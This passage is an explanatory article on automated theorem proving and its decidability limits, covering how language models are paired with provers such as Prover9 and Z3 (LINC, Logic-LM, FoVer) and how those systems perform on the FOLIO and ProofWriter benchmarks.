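| CoqHammer | 399 | 772 |

A trained network usually did worse than the default configuration on collections other than its own. The one exception was the TPTP network, which did better than the default on Mizar40, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed TPTP's 1,840 Mizar library problems from the training data. They suspect that the networks mainly learn to handle the way each collection encodes its problems. A single network trained on all four collections for 17 days achieved between 95% and 101% of the specialised networks' results. English arguments translated into logic would be another kind of problem, so a network trained on mathematics may not help with them.

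Another experiment compared learned selection with ordering. Vampire solved 55.3% of the TPTP problems in its default configuration and 40.4% without ordering restrictions. A trained network raised the unordered version to 61.3%, so good selection can more than make up for the extra clauses generated without ordering. The default configuration with its own network did better still, at 70.3%.

Portfolios gain less because their varied configurations already solve many of the same problems. After 20 days of searching for good configurations, a portfolio that included neural configurations solved 4.1% more TPTP problems in total than one without them. At the time limit of about 12 seconds, it solved 12.2% more.

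A badly trained network can waste time or leave a necessary clause unprocessed forever, but it can't make Vampire accept an invalid step, because it only selects the next clause to process and doesn't change the inference rules.

### Checking a prover's proof with Lean

The remaining risk is an error in the prover itself. Vampire has around 200 inference rules, and Šinkarovs and Rawson note that it lacks a *kernel*, a small core program that checks every proof, and recommend treating its proofs as untrusted. One solution is to have Vampire find the proof and Lean, a proof assistant with a kernel, check it.

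Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026) extended Vampire to write its proofs as Lean files. Each file declares the symbols and states every inference as a small theorem that the parent clauses imply the new clause. Vampire supplies the substitution it used, so Lean doesn't have to search for it. An automatic procedure in Lean then proves the remaining variable-free step. The last part of the file combines these theorems into a proof by contradiction of the original claim. It also justifies the Skolem functions, using a Lean theorem that if every x has a suitable y, then some function picks one for each x.

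In a test on problems from TPTP, Lean confirmed 3,785 of Vampire's 3,860 proofs for problems already in clause form, and 3,296 of 3,897 for problems that Vampire first had to convert into clauses. Most of the failures were timeouts. Others came from inferences that the translation didn't yet support, or from bugs in the new software, so a failed check does not mean that Vampire's proof was wrong.

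The Equational Theories Project also rebuilt its provers' results in Lean, using theorems that the participants had stated there in their own definitions. This also protects against giving the prover the wrong statement. Bolan and colleagues describe how they sometimes misplaced a "for every" when typing formulas into Prover9, which applies "for every" to the whole formula when a variable is unmarked. This led to false "proofs" of the only implication between finite structures that the project has not been able to settle. Prover9 had proved the mistyped formula, so Lean would have revealed the mistake if used to prove the implication as originally stated there, but not if used to check the steps against a copy of the mistyped formula.

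## Why testing a claim and its negation can leave the answer open

Lean can check a proof only after a prover has found one. Failing to find a proof that Ana ordered soup does not show that she didn't order it. To learn whether the premises rule the claim out, a program must also search for a proof of its negation. The *two-sided test* runs both searches. One looks for a contradiction in the premises plus ¬Soup(ana), which would prove the claim. The other looks for a contradiction in the premises plus Soup(ana), which would prove its negation.

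The original premises were that every guest ordered fish or soup, that nobody who ordered fish was ill, that Ana was a guest, and that she was ill. Small changes to them produce all four possible outcomes:

| Contradiction with ¬Soup(ana)? | Contradiction with Soup(ana)? | Outcome | Change to the dinner premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| found | not found | only the claim proved | none |
| not found | found | only its negation proved | replace "Ana was ill" with "Ana ordered fish" and "nobody ordered both dishes" |
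| found | found | both proved | add "Ana ordered fish" |
| not found | not found | neither proved | remove "Ana was ill" |

Failing to find a proof does not show that none exists. If only the claim has been proved so far, the search for a proof of its negation may have run out of time, and the premises may still turn out to contradict each other. The last row is hard to interpret for the same reason.

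### Why both searches can fail

Without the premise that Ana was ill, the dinner premises leave the claim open. In one situation, Ana ordered only fish and was well. In another, she ordered only soup. The remaining premises are all true in both situations, but the claim is false in the first and true in the second. The premises therefore entail neither the claim nor its negation, and the correct verdict is *Unknown*. Logicians call such a claim *independent* of the premises.

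Both searches can also fail when the premises do settle the claim, because finding the proof takes more time or memory than the prover is allowed. With a higher limit, one of the searches would succeed. When the claim is independent, neither search can succeed at any limit, and the searches may run forever. A user who stops them after a minute can't tell which case applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* describes the same difficulty for human mathematicians, who are certain once they find a proof but, if they fail to find one, still don't know whether one exists.

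### What Church and Turing proved

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, in finitely many steps, whether any given first-order formula is true in every situation. This is called the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"). Such a procedure would also decide whether finitely many premises entail a claim, because they do exactly when "if the premises, then the claim" is true in every situation.

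Turing (1936) pointed out that the problem would be easy if every formula or its negation were provable. A machine could then list all provable formulas until it reached one of the two. But for many formulas, such as the claim about Ana without the premise about her illness, neither is provable, and the machine would go on listing forever.

To show that no other method works either, Turing translated questions about computing machines into questions about proof. For any machine, he wrote a formula that describes how it runs. Some predicates specify which symbol is on each square of the tape at each step, and others specify which square the machine is reading and what state it is in. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a "for every" statement about consecutive steps. The formula means that if this description holds, then a 0 appears somewhere on the tape at some step. If the machine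 does print a 0, following its run step by step gives a proof of the formula. Conversely, if the formula is provable, it is true of the machine, so the machine prints a 0. A program that decided which formulas are provable could therefore decide which machines ever print a 0.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program prints a 0. The usual modern argument, a variant of Turing's, supposes that some program H can. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p, uses H to check whether p prints a 0 when given its own text, and prints a 0 exactly when H answers no. When D is given its own text, it prints a 0 if H answers that it doesn't and prints no 0 if H answers that it does, so H is wrong about D.

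Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, used a different argument. He had already shown that no procedure decides what is provable in a system containing a certain amount of arithmetic. The arithmetic he needed has finitely many axioms, so he joined them into a single formula U. A statement is provable in the arithmetical system exactly when "if U, then the statement" is provable in pure first-order logic, once suitable variables have replaced the arithmetical symbols. A procedure that decided provability in pure logic would therefore also decide it in the arithmetical system, which is impossible.

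Entailment is nevertheless *semi-decidable*, which means that some procedure always stops with "yes" when the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. A refutation-complete prover with a fair search is such a procedure. A program that alternates steps between the two searches of the two-sided test will eventually stop if the premises entail the claim or its negation, but it may run forever if they entail neither.

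A better program could recognise some of the Unknown cases, but no program can recognise them all. McCune (2003) notes in *Mace4 Reference Manual and Guide* that satisfiability is not even semi-decidable. If a procedure could confirm every satisfiable set of clauses, one could run it alongside a resolution search on the same clauses. One of the two would always stop with an answer, so together they would solve the problem that Church and Turing proved unsolvable. A program that recognised every Unknown case could be used to confirm every satisfiable set, because if the premises are any set of clauses and the claim is a statement they never mention, such as "it rained", the correct verdict is Unknown exactly when the premises are satisfiable.

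### Premises that need infinitely many things

Three short premises are enough to keep both searches running forever:

- Nothing comes before itself: ¬Before(x, x)
- If x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z: ¬Before(x, y) ∨ ¬Before(y, z) ∨ Before(x, z)
- Everything comes before something: Before(x, n(x)), where n is a Skolem function

The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfy these premises, but no finite collection does. If you start from any member and keep moving to a later one, you can never return to a member you have already visited, because the second premise would then place that member before itself. Each move therefore needs a new member, and a finite collection eventually runs out. Lampert and Nakano (2020), in *Deciding Simple Infinity Axiom Sets with One Binary Relation*, recount that Hilbert and Paul Bernays used this example to show that one can't always establish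 consistency by exhibiting a finite situation.

The claim that something comes first, with nothing before it, is true of 0, 1, 2 and so on but false of the integers, which extend without end in both directions, so it is independent of the premises. Plain resolution can't show this, because it derives Before(x, n(n(x))), then Before(x, n(n(n(x)))), and so on without end, whether it starts with the claim or with its negation. A program that looks for finite situations will try every size without success. Lampert and Nakano report that provers widely fail on premises of this kind, although special rules for transitive relations help with a few.

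Such premises also arise in practical work. *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) describes a simple machine that works in rounds and repeats values it has output before. One premise states that any value output after the starting round was also output in some earlier round. If each round has only finitely many rounds before it, every value must also have been output in the starting round. But the premises don't require that number to be finite, so they allow an endless sequence of ever earlier rounds, all later than the start and all with the same value.

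Vampire and the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5 failed on all 21 problems of this type in the study. (An SMT solver tests whether formulas can be true together, using methods other than resolution.) Elad and colleagues' program, FEST, found an infinite situation for each problem by describing it in finite terms. For the machine, the description has one node for the starting round and another for all the other rounds, which are numbered 0, −1, −2 and so on, so subtracting 1 gives the previous round. Testing whether a formula is true in this description becomes a question about adding and comparing integers, which is decidable. From the result, the user can also see that a premise is missing, namely that every value has an earliest round. Existing solvers find the proof once this premise is added.

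### Evidence for an Unknown verdict

To establish Unknown, a program has to show that the premises are satisfiable together with the claim and also with its negation. It can do this by finding a *model* for each combination, which is a situation where all the statements are true. Mace4, which McCune wrote at Argonne, looks for finite models. For a given size n, it numbers the objects in the situation from 0 to n − 1 and creates a table of values for each predicate and function. It then writes out every instance of every clause, which gives n^v instances for a clause with v variables. It fills in the tables one cell at a time, works out which other entries must follow, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. If no model of that size exists, it can try the next size.

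Suppose Mace4 is given ¬Soup(ana) and the dinner premises, without the premise that Ana was ill, and uses 0 for Ana. Guest(0) is true and Soup(0) is false, so Fish(0) must be true and Ill(0) must be false. Anyone else can be a person who was well and not a guest, which completes the tables. Mace4 also finds a model when Soup(ana) replaces ¬Soup(ana). The premises are therefore consistent with both claims, so the answer is Unknown.

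*Prover9 Manual Version 2009-02A* (2009) suggests running Prover9 and Mace4 in parallel on the same file, with Prover9 looking for a proof and Mace4 for a counterexample. Testing both a claim and its negation this way takes four searches. When Mace4 finds nothing, its exit code shows whether it reached a time limit or completed the search, but a completed search rules out only models up to the largest size it tried.

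The other kind of evidence is saturation. A prover with complete settings derives the empty clause from any contradictory set, so if it runs out of new inferences without doing so, the clauses are satisfiable. In the same dinner example with ¬Soup(ana), a prover derives Fish(ana), ¬Ill(ana) and a few weaker clauses, then stops. It also stops without the empty clause when it starts with Soup(ana) instead. The settings must be complete because an incomplete search can run out of inferences even if the clauses are contradictory. Šinkarovs and Rawson note that Vampire may stop without an answer in some incomplete configurations.

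Saturation can succeed where a search for a finite model can't, but it is hard to see from the saturated clauses what model they describe. Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026), in *Case Study*, explain how to get an explicit model from them when all the premises are equations. Variable-free terms name the elements of the model, and the equations serve as rules for rewriting a term into a smaller one in the prover's ordering. Two terms name the same element when they rewrite to the same final term. For example, if f(x, y) = f(y, x) and the ordering places a below b, then f(b, a) rewrites to f(a, b), and f(f(b, a), a) ends up as f(a, f(a, b)). The model may be infinite, but a program can compute the value of any term in it.

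*Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (Janota, 2025) compares the two kinds of evidence on all the project's implications between algebraic laws. Vampire alternated between its finite model finder and its usual search, with time limits of up to ten minutes. It proved all 8,173,585 implications that hold and refuted 13,854,295 of those that fail, 814 by saturation and the rest with finite models. The 1,062 it left unsolved all fail. Every failing implication is a case of Unknown, because all these laws are true in a structure with one element, so no law entails that another is false.

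Only 310 of the unsolved implications need an infinite counterexample. The others have finite counterexamples that the search did not reach. Janota and colleagues write that model finders usually face too many combinations above about 20 elements, so a large finite model can be harder to find than an infinite one. They examined 817 implications that Vampire had refuted by saturation, and a longer search found finite counterexamples for 513. At least 196 of the remaining 304 have only infinite counterexamples. In one such case the clauses were saturated from the start, so the prover had nothing to infer, while a finite model finder could have searched forever. Independent checking programs confirmed the rewriting rules for 261 of the 304.

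### Problems that a program can always decide

Church and Turing's result concerns first-order logic as a whole, many parts of which are decidable. By 1936 logicians already had decision methods for several of these parts, including statements that use only properties of single things and no relations. The dinner argument uses only such statements. But Lampert and Nakano point out that adding a single two-place relation, such as Before, makes the problem as hard as it is for all of first-order logic.

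Problems with relations are still decidable if their clauses contain finitely many names and no functions. With k names, a clause with v variables has k^v ground instances, so the whole set of instances is finite. By Herbrand's theorem, the clauses are contradictory exactly when these instances are. The instances contain finitely many simple statements, so a program can try every combination of true and false. The dinner has one name and four predicates, which gives four simple statements and 16 combinations. A combination that makes all the instances true describes a model with at most k members, so if a finite model finder has tried every size up to k without success, there is no model.

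Ordinary resolution may still run forever on such problems. The second premise about Before can resolve with itself to give a clause about four things in a row, then five, then six. The prover is guaranteed to stop if it works with the instances or uses a strategy that prevents such chains.

There must be no functions after the conversion to clauses, and the conversion can introduce them. "Everyone phoned somebody" contains no function in English or in first-order notation, but it becomes Phoned(x, p(x)), and the function p generates infinitely many names, such as p(ana) and p(p(ana)). Its negation, that some person phoned nobody, needs only one new name. Resolution tries to prove a statement by adding its negation and deriving a contradiction. If the claim is "everyone phoned somebody", the search for a proof of the claim can therefore be decidable by this method while the search for a proof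 of its negation is not.

Some functions still leave the list of names finite if the logic separates different kinds of things. In the sentence "everyone who tried every dish was ill", the Skolem function d takes a person and returns a dish. If d applies only to people, it can't be applied to the dish d(ana), so d(d(ana)) is not a name and the list stays finite. Elad and colleagues use this broader version of the function-free case, which allows functions as long as they never lead from one kind of thing back to the same kind.

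### Short problems with very long proofs

Even a decidable problem can take too long. Suppose eleven guests had ten chairs, and no two guests shared a chair. The claim that some guest had no chair is easy to verify by counting. To prove it by resolution, a program adds the negated claim, which gives eleven clauses of the form "this guest sat on chair 1, or chair 2, … or chair 10". The premise that no two guests shared a chair becomes 550 clauses, one for each pair of guests and each chair.

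Logicians call these *pigeonhole formulas*, with n + 1 pigeons and n holes in place of guests and chairs. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the size of every resolution refutation of them grows exponentially with the number of holes. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) gives the lower bound as 2^Ω(n). The obvious refutation takes about 2^n steps, times a factor that grows much more slowly, and according to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, Haken's theorem shows that this is almost the best possible. With 50 chairs there are 63,801 clauses, which a computer can store easily, but 2^50 is more than a million billion. Better clause selection can't avoid the exponential growth, because the theorem applies to every refutation, however the prover finds it.

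In a two-sided test, the search with the claim itself might quickly find a model in which one guest stands, while the search with the negated claim times out. A program that reports every timeout as Unknown would then give the wrong verdict, because the premises entail the claim.

Adding stronger rules doesn't necessarily help. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, Braun (2026) studied an extension of resolution that can also reason about whether sums of variables are odd or even. With substantial help from Claude and GPT models, he proved a similar bound for a version of the problem that gives each pigeon's hole as a binary number. For n = 2^ℓ holes, with ℓ at least 32, every refutation in this system has more than exp(n/(32768ℓ²)) lines, which is more than 10^55 when ℓ = 32.

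### When both searches succeed

If a program proves both the claim and its negation, the premises contradict each other and therefore entail every claim. With "Ana ordered fish" added to the original dinner premises, a prover can derive ¬Ill(ana) and then the empty clause without using the claim. The same refutation would prove both that Ben was a guest and that he wasn't.

A program that stops after its first success will miss this. If it finds the refutation while testing ¬Soup(ana), it reports that Ana ordered soup and gives no sign of the problem with the premises.

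A search that starts only from the claim can also miss a contradiction in the premises. Suppose the premises are A and ¬A, and the claim is B. If the set of support holds only ¬B in one search and only B in the other, both searches stop at once because neither clause has anything to resolve with. The program reports Unknown, although the premises entail both B and ¬B. A separate search on the premises alone would find the contradiction in one step.

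### When failure to prove counts as "no"

The verdict Unknown depends on an *open-world* reading of the premises, in which a statement they don't settle may be true or false. People often give lists a *closed-world* reading, which treats a statement as false unless the information given establishes it. For example, if a guest list names Ana and Carl, most readers conclude that Ben was not a guest.

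Prolog applies this idea through *negation as failure*, in which "not p" succeeds when the search for a proof of p ends without finding one. Miller recounts how Keith Clark justified the rule in 1978 by replacing "if" with "if and only if". Under this change, a person was a guest if and only if that person was Ana or Carl. If different names also stand for different people, then by ordinary logic Ben was not a guest. Negation as failure is thus sound for a stronger set of premises than those originally written.

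Unlike entailment, negation as failure can lose conclusions when new information is added. Adding a premise never removes anything that the earlier premises entailed, but adding Ben to the guest list makes the earlier conclusion "Ben was not a guest" false. Negation as failure also gives no answer if Prolog's search goes into an endless loop.

Such loops can arise when rules refer to each other through "not". Suppose Ana came if Ben did not come, and Ben came if Ana did not. Did Ana come? Logicians have developed several readings of "not" that give different answers:

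- Prolog's procedure never ends.
- The *well-founded* reading makes the statement undefined.
- The *stable-model* readings consider every consistent way to resolve the loop, with each true statement supported by a rule. Here either Ana came or Ben did. The *credulous* version accepts whatever is true in at least one of these, so its answer is yes. The *skeptical* version accepts only what is true in all of them, so its answer is no.

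In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow the reading a prompt specifies. They generated 120 small sets of rules, used solvers to compute the correct answer under each reading, and translated the rules into English. All four readings give the same answer for 30 of the sets but not for the other 90. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt named a reading.

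| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Prolog-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| Llama3-8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |

When o4-mini made mistakes under the well-founded reading, it usually identified the loop as undefined but then treated the undefined statement as false. DeepSeek-R1 scored low partly because of the answer format. About 80% of its written reasoning on the undefined cases reached the right conclusion, but it gave the matching answer option in only 26%.

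Some of the smaller models' correct answers are also partly luck. When three rules form a loop through "not", there may be no consistent way to resolve it. Every statement then counts as true in all resolutions, because there are none, so the skeptical answer is yes. A model that ignores "not" and follows the rules also answers yes. Two of the smaller models got 23 and 25 of these 30 cases right under the skeptical reading, but only 3 and 2 under the credulous reading, where the answer is no.

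Bao and colleagues shuffled the rules, which does not affect the correct answers. The three smaller models changed their answer in 54% to 67% of cases, compared with at most 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt named no reading, those two models agreed on all 120 sets. They gave a definite answer only if the loop had at least one consistent resolution and all its resolutions agreed. Otherwise, they said the answer could not be determined. This policy matches none of the four readings, so a user who wants a particular reading has to specify it. The sets were artificial and about the same size, so the perfect scores may not carry over to longer or messier rulebooks.

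The smaller models did much better when they only had to translate the rules and a solver worked out the answer. On 44 further sets under the well-founded reading, Qwen2.5-coder's score rose from 59% to 95%, DeepSeek-R1's from 62% to 89%, and Llama3's from 49% to 74%. Most of the remaining errors came from the translation.

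## LINC: a language model translates and a prover decides

The smaller models in that test did better when they only had to translate and a solver did the reasoning. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had already divided the work this way for first-order logic. A language model translates the premises and the claim into formulas, and Prover9 does all the deduction and decides whether the claim follows.

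### How LINC reaches a verdict

The language model receives instructions and eight solved examples. Each example gives the premises and the claim in English, then repeats every sentence with its formula underneath. For instance, "All woodware is dispensable" is followed by ∀x (Woodware(x) → Dispensable(x)), typed in keyboard characters. The model then translates the new problem in the same format, without extra training.

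LINC then applies the two-sided test. In a talk about the paper, also titled *LINC*, Gomber explains that the system calls Prover9 once to prove the claim and once to prove its negation. According to its manual (2009), Prover9 always searches by refutation, so it negates each goal itself. LINC answers True if Prover9 proves the claim, False if it proves the negation, and Uncertain (the datasets' word for Unknown) if it proves neither. LINC has no separate answer for contradictory premises, so if a translation makes the premises contradict each other, it can answer True or False for any claim.

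An Uncertain verdict is well founded only if both searches stopped because no inferences were left, not because time ran out. Prover9's manual lists a different exit code for each case. Garrette and Klein wrote *Interface to the Prover9 Theorem Prover* for NLTK, the Python library whose formula format LINC uses. Their code returns "no proof" after an exhausted search, but raises an error when Prover9 exceeds its memory limit or its time limit, which is 60 seconds by default. Olausson and colleagues don't specify a time limit for LINC or say how it counts a search that reaches one. Most of their test problems are short, but at least one has a rule of the form "if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C", and plain resolution can run forever on such rules.

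A single translation often contains a syntax error that prevents the prover from starting its search. This happened in 13% of GPT-4's translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 38% of those by StarCoder+, a smaller open model. The most common error was to use one symbol with different numbers of arguments, as in Summer(July4) and Loves(Alex, Summer). LINC therefore samples ten translations, with enough randomness that they differ, and runs Prover9 on each. It discards those with syntax errors and gives the most common verdict among the rest. If two verdicts tie, it takes the one that came first.

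The vote can also correct some errors of meaning. Suppose the premises are that all squares have four sides and that all four-sided things are shapes, and the claim is that all squares are shapes. GPT-3.5 once wrote FourSides(x) in the first premise and FourSided(x) in the second. Prover9 treats these as unrelated predicates, so it cannot resolve the clauses ¬Square(x) ∨ FourSides(x) and ¬FourSided(y) ∨ Shape(y) with each other, and it returns Uncertain. If most of the other translations use the same predicate in both premises, LINC still answers True.

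Voting doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. In one test, GPT-4 produced no usable translation for two of the 182 problems. If each of its ten translations of a problem had an independent 13% chance of a syntax error, all ten would fail for only about one problem in 700 million.

### FOLIO and ProofWriter

Olausson and colleagues tested LINC on two datasets, both with the labels True, False and Uncertain. In one, *FOLIO*, experts wrote the problems in fairly natural English and supplied a formula for each premise. The researchers took its 204 validation problems and removed 22 that had errors. In eight, the official label did not match what the official formulas entail. The other 14 had unbalanced brackets or a different number of formulas than premises. The remaining 182 problems average 5.3 premises.

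A program generated the problems in *ProofWriter*, so their sentences are short and uniform, such as "The cow is blue" or "If someone is quiet and nice then they are cold". The researchers used 360 problems from its open-world part, with 20 for each combination of label and proof depth. Depth is the number of steps in the shortest proof, from 0 to 5. The problems have 18.8 premises on average. ProofWriter doesn't include formulas, so the eight solved examples came from FOLIO in both tests. The models therefore had to translate much longer lists of premises than the examples contained.

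The researchers compared LINC with three ways of using the same models without a prover. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, called *scratchpad*, it wrote the formulas and then worked out the answer itself. In the third, called *chain of thought*, it reasoned step by step in English before answering. All three also used ten samples and a majority vote.

With LINC, GPT-4 reached 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points more than with chain of thought, and GPT-3.5 reached 96.4%. StarCoder+ with LINC scored 10 points higher than GPT-4 with chain of thought, although it is probably a much smaller model. LINC's advantage grew with proof length. When a proof took two or more steps, GPT-3.5 with chain of thought did no better than guessing, but with LINC it was almost perfect at every depth. A longer proof doesn't make the individual sentences harder to translate, and Prover9 can easily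 handle five steps. Writing formulas without using a prover made little difference, since scratchpad did no better than answering directly.

The results on FOLIO were closer:

| Model | LINC | Best method without a prover |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 56.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4 | 72.5% | 75.3% |

For GPT-4, the best other method was chain of thought. Its lead amounts to five problems and was not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

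### A proof that stalls on a missing premise

LINC with GPT-4 answered Uncertain on a FOLIO problem whose correct label is True. The premises are that books contain knowledge, that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, that a person who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. The claim is that Harry is smarter than before.

Here are GPT-4's formulas as clauses, with the negated claim and the resolvents that follow from it:

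| No. | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Book(x) ∨ Contains(x, knowledge) | premise |
| 2 | ¬Person(x) ∨ ¬Reads(x, y) ∨ ¬Book(y) ∨ Gains(x, knowledge) | premise |
| 3 | ¬Gains(x, knowledge) ∨ Smarter(x) | premise |
| 4 | Reads(harry, walden) | premise |
| 5 | ¬Smarter(harry) | negated claim |
| 6 | ¬Gains(harry, knowledge) | 3 and 5, with harry for x |
| 7 | ¬Person(harry) ∨ ¬Reads(harry, y) ∨ ¬Book(y) | 2 and 6, with harry for x |
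| 8 | ¬Person(harry) ∨ ¬Book(walden) | 7 and 4, with walden for y |

Prover9 can't remove the two literals in clause 8 because no clause contains an unnegated Person or Book literal. The other possible resolutions don't produce one either, so the search runs out of inferences. Adding Person(harry) would reduce clause 8 to ¬Book(walden), and adding Book(walden) as well would give the empty clause.

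The second search, which starts with Smarter(harry) instead of clause 5, also fails. No clause contains ¬Smarter, so Smarter(harry) can't resolve with anything, and the remaining premises don't contradict each other.

The correct verdict on these formulas is "Uncertain." If Harry is a parrot, for example, all of them can be true whether or not he is smarter. But the English problem leaves no real doubt about Harry, because readers assume from his name that he is a person, and the fourth premise calls *Walden* a book. GPT-4 left out both facts. It also kept the condition "person" in the second premise but dropped it from the third.

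A translation can also lose information through its choice of predicates. From the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician, GPT-4 wrote GermanPolitician(HeinrichSchmidt). Prover9 then couldn't prove that he was German or Russian, because no formula connects GermanPolitician with German. In another problem, the proof needed the fact that Barutin Cove is a cove, which a prover can't infer from the name BarutinCove.

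### Why LINC answers Uncertain so often

Leaving out a premise can destroy a proof but never create one, so translations that only lose information push LINC's answers toward Uncertain. The results for GPT-4 on FOLIO show this clearly:

| | LINC | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Answered Uncertain | 57% | 41% |
| Precision on True and False | 93% | 81% |
| Recall on True and False | 60% | 75% |

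*Precision* is the share of True and False answers that were correct. *Recall* is the share of problems labelled True or False that the method got right. LINC gave about 75 True or False answers and got about 5 wrong, while chain of thought gave about 107 and got about 20 wrong.

LINC's Uncertain answers were much less reliable. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) reports that only 65 of these 182 problems (36%) are labeled Uncertain. LINC gave that answer about 104 times, and its overall accuracy implies that only about 60% of those answers were right. A user could put a lot of trust in a True from LINC, but an Uncertain often meant only that the translation had lost information.

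A translation can also make a premise too strong, and then Prover9 may prove something that doesn't follow from the original text. "Either … or" often causes trouble because it sometimes allows both options and sometimes doesn't. FOLIO's own formulas treat it inconsistently, allowing both options for "an animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" but not for "a man is either kind or evil".

Chain of thought failed in other ways. In one problem, GPT-4 correctly wrote that nothing in the premises suggested platypuses were reptiles, then answered False instead of Uncertain. In another, the premises were that students with an F1 visa must apply for a work permit and that Mike, a student, must apply for one. GPT-4 concluded that Mike had an F1 visa, which doesn't follow.

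It also missed proofs that begin by assuming the claim. In one problem, the question is whether a Greyhound is a Boeing 707. If it is, then it is a plane, so it is empty and can't transport multiple passengers, and therefore it is not an airline. But by another premise, if Greyhound is not an airline, there are no Greyhound planes. This is a contradiction, so the answer is False. None of GPT-4's ten chains of thought started this way, whereas a refutation prover makes such an assumption in every search.

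Because the two methods fail for different reasons, they mostly fail on different problems. LINC got 50 of the 182 problems wrong and chain of thought got 45 wrong, but both failed on only 21. Olausson and colleagues found that 16 of those 21 were ambiguous or contained mistakes. Always choosing the right method for each problem would have solved 161 problems, or 88%.

### Logic-LM and SatLM

Two other groups published similar systems in the same year. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a system in which the language model translates each problem into a symbolic language suited to the task, a solver computes the answer, and a final component turns the result back into English. The system uses Prover9 for FOLIO and Pyke, a program that applies rules to facts, for ProofWriter. If the solver can't process the formulas, the language model gets the error message and tries again.

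This kind of repair loop can fix an unbalanced bracket or a symbol with the wrong number of arguments. It can't help with the Harry problem, because the formulas there are syntactically valid and Prover9 reports no error.

*SatLM* (2023) uses a satisfiability solver, which tests whether a set of statements can all be true at once. The language model writes the problem as constraints in Python syntax, because models have seen a lot of Python in training. It also includes the original English as comments next to the constraints, which made the translations more accurate. *SatLM* applies the same approach to arithmetic problems, which LINC doesn't attempt.

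The choice of symbolic language can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025), 95.5% of answers on the ProofWriter dataset were correct when problems were translated into first-order logic, but 68.3% were correct with SAT, a format for satisfiability solvers. On the LogicalDeduction dataset, SAT gave 90% and first-order logic 42%. The researchers therefore had a language model choose the format for each problem.

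### What later work kept and changed

GPT-4 and the other models in the LINC study are now several generations old. Canoğlu and Qara reran LINC with the same prompts and procedure on five newer models, mostly small and inexpensive. They used the same 182 FOLIO problems and a new sample of 225 from ProofWriter. The table gives the average accuracy over the five models.

| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter |
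|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Chain of thought | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 96.4% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 81.6% |

LINC still did much better than chain of thought on ProofWriter and slightly worse on FOLIO. Logic-LM, tested with its repair loop switched off, used a chain-of-thought answer whenever its formulas failed to run, so its lead on FOLIO doesn't show that its translations were better.

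The tendency to answer Uncertain has also persisted. Canoğlu and Qara built a system that translates the whole problem for Prover9. On FOLIO it correctly labelled 96% of the Uncertain problems, but only 71% of the True ones and 62% of the False ones. When it answered Uncertain, it was right two-thirds of the time.

Researchers have tried several ways to recover the lost information. *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) kept the combination of a language model and Prover9 but tested adding world knowledge in logical form. Facts such as Person(harry) would complete the proof about Harry. The verdict then depends on the added facts as well as the user's premises, so a false addition could lead to a false proof. Olausson and colleagues had suggested translating the formulas back into English and comparing them with the original sentences, and later systems check translations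 in related ways.

The system in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also retries translations, but it doesn't explain the mistake to the model, because errors of meaning are hard to locate and showing the model its previous attempt made little difference. It requests a new translation if the formulas don't run or if the prover's verdict differs from the known correct label. Comparing verdicts with labels works on a test set, but not for a user who doesn't yet know the answer.

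Canoğlu and Qara's main system divides the work differently. The language model reasons in English and gives its own verdict, and Prover9 checks each step separately. If the model answers Uncertain, Prover9 tries to prove the claim and then its negation, using the premises and the steps it has confirmed. This system averaged 88.4% on FOLIO with the same five models, 10.3 points higher than LINC.

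## FoVer: checking written reasoning with a solver

*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) checks whether the conclusion of an existing argument, such as a language model's chain of thought, follows from its premises, whereas LINC works out the answer to a question. An argument can pass this test even if its premises are false. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures.

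LINC's test problems came with the premises and the claim already separated. With ordinary prose, the language model has to work out which sentences are premises and which are conclusions. Writers also often leave out facts that their readers know.

### Writing the argument as Python

A language model translates the argument into a Python function that builds the formulas for Z3, an SMT solver. Pei and colleagues chose Python, as in *SatLM*, because models know it well. Their prompt contains solved examples, each of which plans the translation in English before giving the code. The function sorts the formulas into four groups:

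- *Claims* are the premises that the text states.
- *Definitions* specify how the predicates behave, for example that a relation is one-to-one.
- *Common knowledge* contains unstated assumptions that the model considers necessary for the conclusion.
- *Conclusions* are the statements to test.

The two facts missing from LINC's proof about Harry, that he is a person and that *Walden* is a book, would count as common knowledge.

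Many translations fail to run because of mismatched types. The code gives every object a type, such as person or city, and a predicate for people can't be applied to a city. The solved examples include argument types in function names to reduce these errors.

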